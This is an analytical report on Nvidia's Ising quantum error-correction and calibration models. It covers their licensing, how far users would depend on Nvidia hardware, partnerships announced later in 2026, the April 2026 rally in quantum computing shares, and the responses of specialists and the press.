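The licence depends on the release:

- **Ising Calibration 1** comes under the NVIDIA Open Model License, which the company wrote itself. The Qwen model underneath it has an Apache 2.0 licence.
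- **Ising Calibration 1.5** comes under OpenMDW 1.1, a permissive licence written for AI models. Its model card also lists Apache 2.0, presumably for the Gemma model underneath.

Nvidia describes both models as ready for commercial use. The change of licence probably matters more to a company's lawyers than to its physicists, because other developers can also use OpenMDW, so the lawyers may already know it. OpenMDW does not cover the decoders, which Nvidia distributes separately, so a company that builds on one has to check the licence on that model's page.

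Nvidia says that anyone who tries version 1 on its servers must also accept its trial terms.

### How far a laboratory would depend on Nvidia

Nvidia's success with CUDA, its software for programming GPUs, is the main reason for concern. Researchers wrote so much code for CUDA that moving to another company's chips became expensive. 24/7 Wall St.'s *NVIDIA's CUDA-Q Logical Layer Is Staking a Quantum Claim* argues that Nvidia is now extending "the CUDA lock-in model" to quantum computing, before useful quantum computers exist.

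The NVQLink proposal partly supports this view. Under its draft requirements, the computer beside the QPU must be programmable in CUDA, which in practice means it needs an Nvidia GPU. It may contain FPGAs or other specialised chips, but only in addition to the GPU.

Other requirements protect the hardware makers, who must be able to reprogram their own control electronics and encrypt the instructions so that Nvidia's part of the system cannot read them. The link uses standard networking equipment, and the circuit design works on FPGAs from several manufacturers. Caldwell and colleagues tested latency on an FPGA from AMD, Nvidia's main rival in GPUs.

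How much of the system needs Nvidia hardware therefore varies by component:

| Component | Does it need Nvidia hardware? |
|---|---|
| Control electronics | No |
| PyMatching and Chromobius | No, they run on ordinary CPUs |
| Surface-code pre-decoders | No, but they are very slow on CPUs |
| Ising Calibration 1 and 1.5 | Nvidia lists only its own GPUs as supported |
| Computer at the GPU end of NVQLink | Yes, under the draft requirements |

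The pre-decoder entry is based on the CPU test by Manor and colleagues. Nvidia gives instructions for using the calibration models with standard open-source programs such as vLLM and Transformers. These programs also support AMD GPUs, so the models may well run on them, but the laboratory would have to test this itself.

The models are the easiest part to replace. A downloaded copy of Ising Calibration keeps working if Nvidia shuts down its hosted service, and an agent can send the same plots to Gemini or unmodified Gemma instead. A laboratory can also change the global decoder that runs after the pre-decoder, or leave out the pre-decoder.

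The real-time layer would be much harder to replace. If a company had spent two years fitting its control electronics to NVQLink, writing its programs around `device_call` and tuning a decoder to respond within microseconds on a particular GPU, it would have to redo much of that work to switch supplier. Open weights do little to reduce this rework. Open-source code helps more, because another chip maker could in principle write a compatible version if somebody paid for it.

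For now, the larger customers have not committed to Nvidia alone. IBM is also working with AMD and a quantum research centre at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia, IBM and Fermilab Join Effort to Advance Quantum Computing*. Laboratories with small error-correction codes can still decode on CPUs or FPGAs, as several have done on live hardware.

### New software and partners, September to December 2026

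Nvidia's announcements after the summer mostly concerned the layers around Ising. On 14 September it released CUDA-Q Logical, which helps researchers design programs for error-corrected machines that nobody has built yet. Changing the algorithm, the error-correcting code or the hardware alters how many qubits the others need, so CUDA-Q Logical lets researchers test combinations of them in simulation. Anna Grassellino, Fermilab's chief technology officer, said a team had done this in three weeks when it would normally have taken about five months.

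Stanciuc also reports an estimate by Iceberg Quantum, working with Diraq, that 150,000 physical qubits could provide 1,000 logical ones. That is 150 physical qubits per logical qubit, compared with 881 for a distance-21 surface code. Nvidia says this is about ten times fewer than previous estimates, but doesn't say whose. *Infleqtion qLDPC NVIDIA CUDA-Q Logical* (Ivezic, 2026) makes a similar point about Infleqtion's library of compact codes, which works with the new software. The encoding ratio is strong, but the code has not run on hardware.

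If such codes succeed, they will also reduce the market for the current Ising decoders, which work only on surface and colour codes. CUDA-Q Logical is useful to Nvidia whichever code the industry adopts.

Nvidia also plans to bring quantum computers to its own GPUs. IonQ plans to install its Superion 256 system at the Nvidia Accelerated Quantum Research Center, as Moadel (2026) reported on 23 September in *IonQ Surges 11% as NVIDIA Research Center Deal Follows Error-Decoder Breakthrough*. On 1 December Infleqtion said it would install its neutral-atom computer, Sqale, at the same centre. NVQLink would connect Sqale to a system with 576 GPUs, according to EconoTimes' *Infleqtion Plans to Link Sqale Quantum System to Nvidia Supercomputer*. The two installations could eventually allow the Ising decoders to be tested on a live processor with Nvidia's engineers in the same building, a test they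 still lack.

Two weeks earlier, on 16 November, Nvidia, IBM and Fermilab had announced plans to work together. IBM (2026) says the partners "intend to launch" a platform that places Nvidia's DGX B200 computers beside IBM's quantum machines, including those with its 120-qubit Nighthawk processor. Researchers would use it to work out how several quantum processors can operate together and to study problems in particle and nuclear physics.

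Part of this work concerns a looser connection than NVQLink's, in which a supercomputer sends jobs to a QPU as it would to any other machine and doesn't need answers within microseconds. IBM, Nvidia and the neutral-atom company Pasqal helped add support for QPUs to Slurm, the program that allocates time on many of the world's largest supercomputers. Slurm previously had no built-in way to represent a QPU, so each site needed its own plugin. The new layer is open source and works with any supplier's hardware, which makes it one of the less restrictive parts of Nvidia's plan.

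At a conference in Washington on 1 December, Nvidia presented its Groq decoding results as progress towards the US Department of Energy's quantum computing targets. The department wants a scientifically useful quantum computer by 2028, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*英伟达发现Groq 3 LPX意外适合量子计算*, 2026). Nvidia says the Groq chips make decoding up to five times as accurate and could cut the number of physical qubits a useful application needs by more than 20%. The two figures are roughly consistent. On a surface code at p = 0.003, reducing logical errors fivefold has the same effect as increasing the code distance by between one and two steps, and the step from 21 down to 19 saves 18% of the qubits. But according to Nvidia's December post, live demonstrations of real-time decoding have so far run on FPGAs, CPUs and GPUs, so the Groq chips still have to be tested with a working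 quantum processor.

IT之家 also reports that Quantum Machines, which makes control electronics, has connected its OPX1000 controller to Nvidia's decoding library through NVQLink. This could matter more to Ising than the larger partnerships, because laboratories that buy the controller wouldn't need to build the link themselves. SEEQC is attempting something similar with its own chip-level connection, which Briski says the company is combining with NVQLink and Ising.

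The only December item about Ising itself came from Atom Computing, which Nvidia had listed as a calibration user in April. Atom Computing said it had deployed an Ising-based agent to calibrate its neutral-atom processors and had improved performance 15-fold on those tasks. The report does not specify the tasks, the baseline or whether "performance" means speed. If it does, this would be the largest gain any Ising user has claimed, but no one could check it unless Atom Computing published the before-and-after times.

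## The rise in quantum computing shares and the wider reception

Investors reacted within hours of the April launch. Shares in quantum computing companies rose sharply that week, and much of the press credited Nvidia for the rise. Nobody tested the decoders on hardware data until months later.

### Share prices from 14 to 17 April

The launch fell on a Tuesday. An asterisk marks a figure from during a trading session rather than its close.

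| Share or index | 14 April | 15 April | 16 April | Week to 16 April* | On Nvidia's list of Ising users? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | +20.2% | +21.0% | +3.3% | +57% | Yes, calibration |
| D-Wave | +9% to 14%* | +22.6% | +3.4% | +46% | No |
| Rigetti | +11.5% | +13.3% | +1.8% | Over 30% | No |
| Quantum Computing Inc. | +9% to 14%* | +16%* | – | Over 20% | No |
| Infleqtion | – | – | – | +25% | Yes, both |
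| S&P 500 | +1.2% | +0.8% | +0.3% | – | – |
| Nasdaq Composite | +2.0% | +1.6% | +0.4% | – | – |

The companies' closing figures for Tuesday are from Barchart (2026), Wednesday's are from Batycka's *Quantum Computing Stocks Surge After NVIDIA Ising Launch*, and Thursday's are from Webull and AllMind's *Stock Market Today, April 16*. The daily figures with asterisks are from Stocktwits and from Suresh's *RGTI, IONQ, QBTS, QUBT, XNDU Stocks Extend 4-Day Rally* (2026). The index figures are from Benzinga's *Meta, Broadcom, IonQ, D-Wave Quantum And Robinhood* (2026), News Quantified and Webull. Most of the weekly figures are from Benzinga's *Quantum Stocks Are Booming* (2026), and the one for Quantum Computing Inc. is from Quartz's *Nvidia's open-source Ising models aim to accelerate quantum error correction and calibration* (2026).

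On Friday 17 April IonQ rose a further 3.4% during trading, to $46.18, according to MarketBeat.

The weekly figures appear to start from the previous Friday's close, so they include Monday, the day before the launch. From Monday's close to Thursday's, IonQ rose 50% and Rigetti 29%, while the S&P 500 rose 2.2% and the Nasdaq 4%. In June Google Finance listed IonQ's beta as 3.18, which means its shares have tended to move about 3% for each 1% move in the market. On that basis, the market's rise accounts for about seven of IonQ's 50 percentage points.

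Nvidia's own shares rose 3.7% on launch day. Meta's rose 4.4% after it extended a partnership with Broadcom, so Nvidia's gain was not unusual for a large technology company that day.

### Other news that week

US shares were already rising for other reasons. Financial News (2026) attributed Tuesday's gains to hopes that ceasefire talks with Iran would resume, and noted that the Nasdaq had risen for ten sessions in a row. It attributed IonQ's jump to the company's own announcement that it had used light to link two separate trapped-ion systems, a step towards a quantum internet. On the same day, IonQ confirmed a contract from DARPA, the US defence research agency, for a programme on combining different kinds of quantum hardware.

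Rigetti was bringing its 108-qubit computer to market. Moadel (2026), in *IonQ Rises 4%, D-Wave Surges 5%, Rigetti Gains 3%*, also cites an $8.4 million order from C-DAC, an Indian government computing centre, for a 108-qubit system. D-Wave's chief executive, Alan Baratz, spoke at a conference that week about the energy efficiency of the company's machines and its revenue growth. Moadel also mentions a $20 million agreement between D-Wave and Florida Atlantic University but gives no date for it, so it may not have been new at the time.

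A report from S&P Global's 451 Research also encouraged buyers. It forecast that the quantum industry's revenue would grow from about $2.5 billion in 2025 to nearly $9 billion in 2026. Other forecasts were for much slower growth. CIO's *Nvidia announces quantum AI models* (2026) reports one of $3 billion by 2028 from the Quantum Economic Development Consortium, an industry body, and Nvidia cited one of more than $11 billion by 2030.

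### How much of the rise came from Ising

The rally began before the launch. Suresh describes Wednesday as the fourth straight day of gains, so the first was the previous Friday. But the largest daily rises came on Tuesday and Wednesday, and they spread across companies with little news of their own. Neither company announcements nor the wider market, which rose by 1% or 2% a day, explains that pattern well. Ising probably caused a good part of the rise, although the 451 Research report and the rally's own momentum make it impossible to say how much.

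The companies most involved with Ising did not gain the most. Infleqtion was the only one of the five that Nvidia listed for both calibration and decoding, yet it rose less than D-Wave or Rigetti, which were on neither list. Xanadu, a photonic computing company also on neither list, rose more than 430% by Thursday. If investors had been pricing in the models' value to each company, Infleqtion should have risen more.

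Some of the enthusiasm for D-Wave may have been a misunderstanding. News Quantified linked the rise in D-Wave's shares to renewed interest in "quantum optimization" after Nvidia released its "Ising-based models". D-Wave is best known for quantum annealers, which belong to the older class of "Ising machines", but Nvidia's networks share only a name with those machines. Quantum annealers don't run the codes that Nvidia's decoders handle.

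Other coverage made similar mistakes. Moadel applied the decoders' advertised speed and accuracy to calibration. Barchart called Rigetti "another key beneficiary" and referred to a "collaboration", although Nvidia had not named Rigetti as a user.

According to Suresh, TD Cowen analyst Krish Sankar called Ising a critical catalyst for speeding up the industry's commercialisation, and Craig Ellis of B. Riley Securities said it could eventually become one for adoption. Suresh got both comments second-hand, and Batycka put similar wording in quotation marks as if the analysts had written it. Invezz (2026) was more sceptical, arguing that the gains reflected optimism rather than any change in revenue or commercial readiness.

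The valuations support Invezz's argument. Based on Barchart's figure of $13 billion for IonQ's market value, the rise from Monday to Thursday added about $5.4 billion, more than 40 times the company's 2025 revenue of $130 million. Barchart valued Rigetti at more than $5 billion, while Moadel gives its 2025 revenue as $7.09 million. Free software that might shorten calibration would not obviously change either company's income on that scale.

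Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Just Pulled Quantum Computing Into Nvidia's Orbit* (2026) called the episode "a niche tooling release turned into a global market event", which seems about right.

### Huang's earlier remarks

In January 2025 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, suggested that practical quantum computers were decades away. His comments set off a steep selloff in quantum computing shares, according to *Quantum computing, AI stocks rise as Nvidia kicks off annual conference*, a Reuters report carried by Fidelity.

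That March, Huang hosted a "Quantum Day" at Nvidia's annual conference and said that quantum computers would solve important problems, but the shares fell, as Dyos (2025) reported in *Fortune*. In Paris in June 2025, he said the field was nearing an "inflection point", and the shares rose. Channelchek's *Quantum Computing Stocks Rally as Industry Momentum Builds on Optimistic Outlook* attributes the rise partly to IBM's plan for a fault-tolerant computer by 2029.

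InvestorPlace's *The Week Nvidia Saved Quantum Computing* blames the sector's fall on Huang's forecast of 15 to 30 years and credits Ising with its recovery. Huang made the forecast 15 months before the launch, not six as the article states. IonQ shares also reached $84.64 at some point after mid-October 2025, so the sector had recovered from his remarks long before Ising.

Some of the April rally in quantum computing shares was a rebound from losses before the launch. IonQ fell about 35.7% between January and March 2026, which Zacks (2026) attributes to the Middle East conflict, supply-chain problems and a wider selloff in technology shares. After the rally, D-Wave was still down about 20% for the year and Rigetti about 15%, according to Quartz.

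### The shares after April

Even after Infleqtion's 25% gain, its shares were 10% below their February listing level at the close on 23 April, according to WTOP's *8 Best Quantum Computing Stocks to Buy in 2026* (2026).

D-Wave's shares had slipped to about $19.30 by 20 May. The next day they rose 33% to $25.74 after the company announced a letter of intent, as Benzinga's *D-Wave Quantum, IBM, Infleqtion, Rigetti Computing And Walmart* (2026) reported. This was a bigger move than on any day of the Ising rally. IonQ's shares climbed to $56.55 by 18 June.

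By September the shares had lost much of their gain. The 13 April figures below are calculated from the next day's close and percentage change. The 24 September figures were taken during trading and come from *IonQ Rises 4% as Post-Breakthrough Buying Continues* (Moadel, 2026).

| | 13 April | 16 April | 24 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| IonQ | $29.76 | $44.68 | $44.08 |
| D-Wave | – | $21.52 | $17.23 |
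| Rigetti | $15.13 | $19.45 | $16.28 |
| S&P 500 | 6,886 | 7,041 | About 7,720 |

Rigetti had lost about three quarters of its April gain, and D-Wave was close to its launch-day closing price of around $16.97. IonQ had held up better, but only after jumping 11% the day before. Moadel links that jump to the plan to install an IonQ computer at Nvidia's research centre and to IonQ's new error decoder.

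The rise did not last. On 12 October, IonQ's shares fell 9% to $36.27, according to Google Finance, within 2% of their closing price on the day Nvidia launched Ising.

### What specialists and journalists said about the models

The most detailed technical response came from Riverlane, a competitor that had evaluated Ising Decoding before the launch and sells its own decoding system, Deltaflow, which runs on FPGAs. In *Why the decoder is the beating heart of quantum error correction*, Joan Camps (2026) praised the pre-decoder's local design because it avoids retraining for each new logical circuit, a key limitation of earlier AI decoders. But Camps also listed three unsolved problems: making the network fast enough for processors with one-microsecond rounds, using larger networks without increasing the running time, and maintaining accuracy in large codes at low error rates.

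Camps measures the last of these with Lambda, the factor by which logical errors fall each time the code distance increases by two. A pre-decoder that lowers Lambda may help a small code but harm a large one. Nvidia's own results for the Fast model at p = 0.003 imply a Lambda about 9% lower than PyMatching's.

Nvidia's researchers acknowledge the loss of accuracy at low error rates and propose further training at those rates. They address speed with parallel decoding, but this doesn't remove the wait at T gates, so Camps's objection about latency still applies to superconducting machines. Riverlane evidently considers the approach worth pursuing, since it has opened a research team in Delft on AI for error correction. Barbara Terhal, the physicist who described the backlog problem in 2013, leads the team.

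Marin Ivezic, a security consultant who follows progress towards code-breaking quantum computers, pointed out that Nvidia had benchmarked the decoders on simple depolarising noise, while errors in real hardware are correlated and harder to handle. Nvidia says users can retrain the network on their own noise. Ivezic agreed that this was where Ising could prove its value, but wanted to see results from deployments first. A leakage test by Infleqtion, an Nvidia partner, partly addressed the concern, but it was a simulation and used the network as released. No group appears to have published a hardware result from a network retrained on its own noise.

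InfoQ's *NVIDIA Launches Ising Open Models for Quantum Computing* (2026) described the early response as "cautious interest" and reported doubts about whether models trained on one kind of hardware would work on another. Since then, Aegiq has said the calibration model worked on its photonic equipment without further training, but the decoders have done badly on recordings from Google's Willow, which uses a different layout.

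InfoQ also said that Ising can adapt to different noise, and contrasted it with "static" tools such as PyMatching. This is nearly backwards, because PyMatching accepts a new noise model as soon as someone supplies one, while a released Ising network keeps the same weights until someone retrains it.

The trade press was most critical of Nvidia's commercial strategy. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia releases open AI models for quantum computing tasks* argued that the open models depend on proprietary software and hardware, and that Nvidia had used the same approach with its models for robotics and language. Ivezic made the same argument and warned of the risk of relying on one dominant supplier. Holger Mueller, an analyst at Constellation Research, was more favourable. The firm quotes him as saying that Nvidia was tackling key problems and that companies would end up using quantum and AI systems together.

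Tom's Hardware overstated the dependence a little, since the decoders can also run, slowly, on CPUs. It also wrote that decoding 2.5 times faster lets a processor perform more operations before its logical qubits fail. But the number of operations depends mainly on the logical error rate, which extra speed barely changes once the decoder keeps up with the hardware.

According to CIO, Nvidia's Sam Stanwyck said at a press briefing the day before the launch that the models had to be open so that researchers could customise and improve them. That answers a complaint about closed models, but Tom's Hardware had made a different one. Stanwyck also said that the GPUs already running the world's AI could run the control plane for quantum hardware, which made Nvidia's interest in selling them clear.
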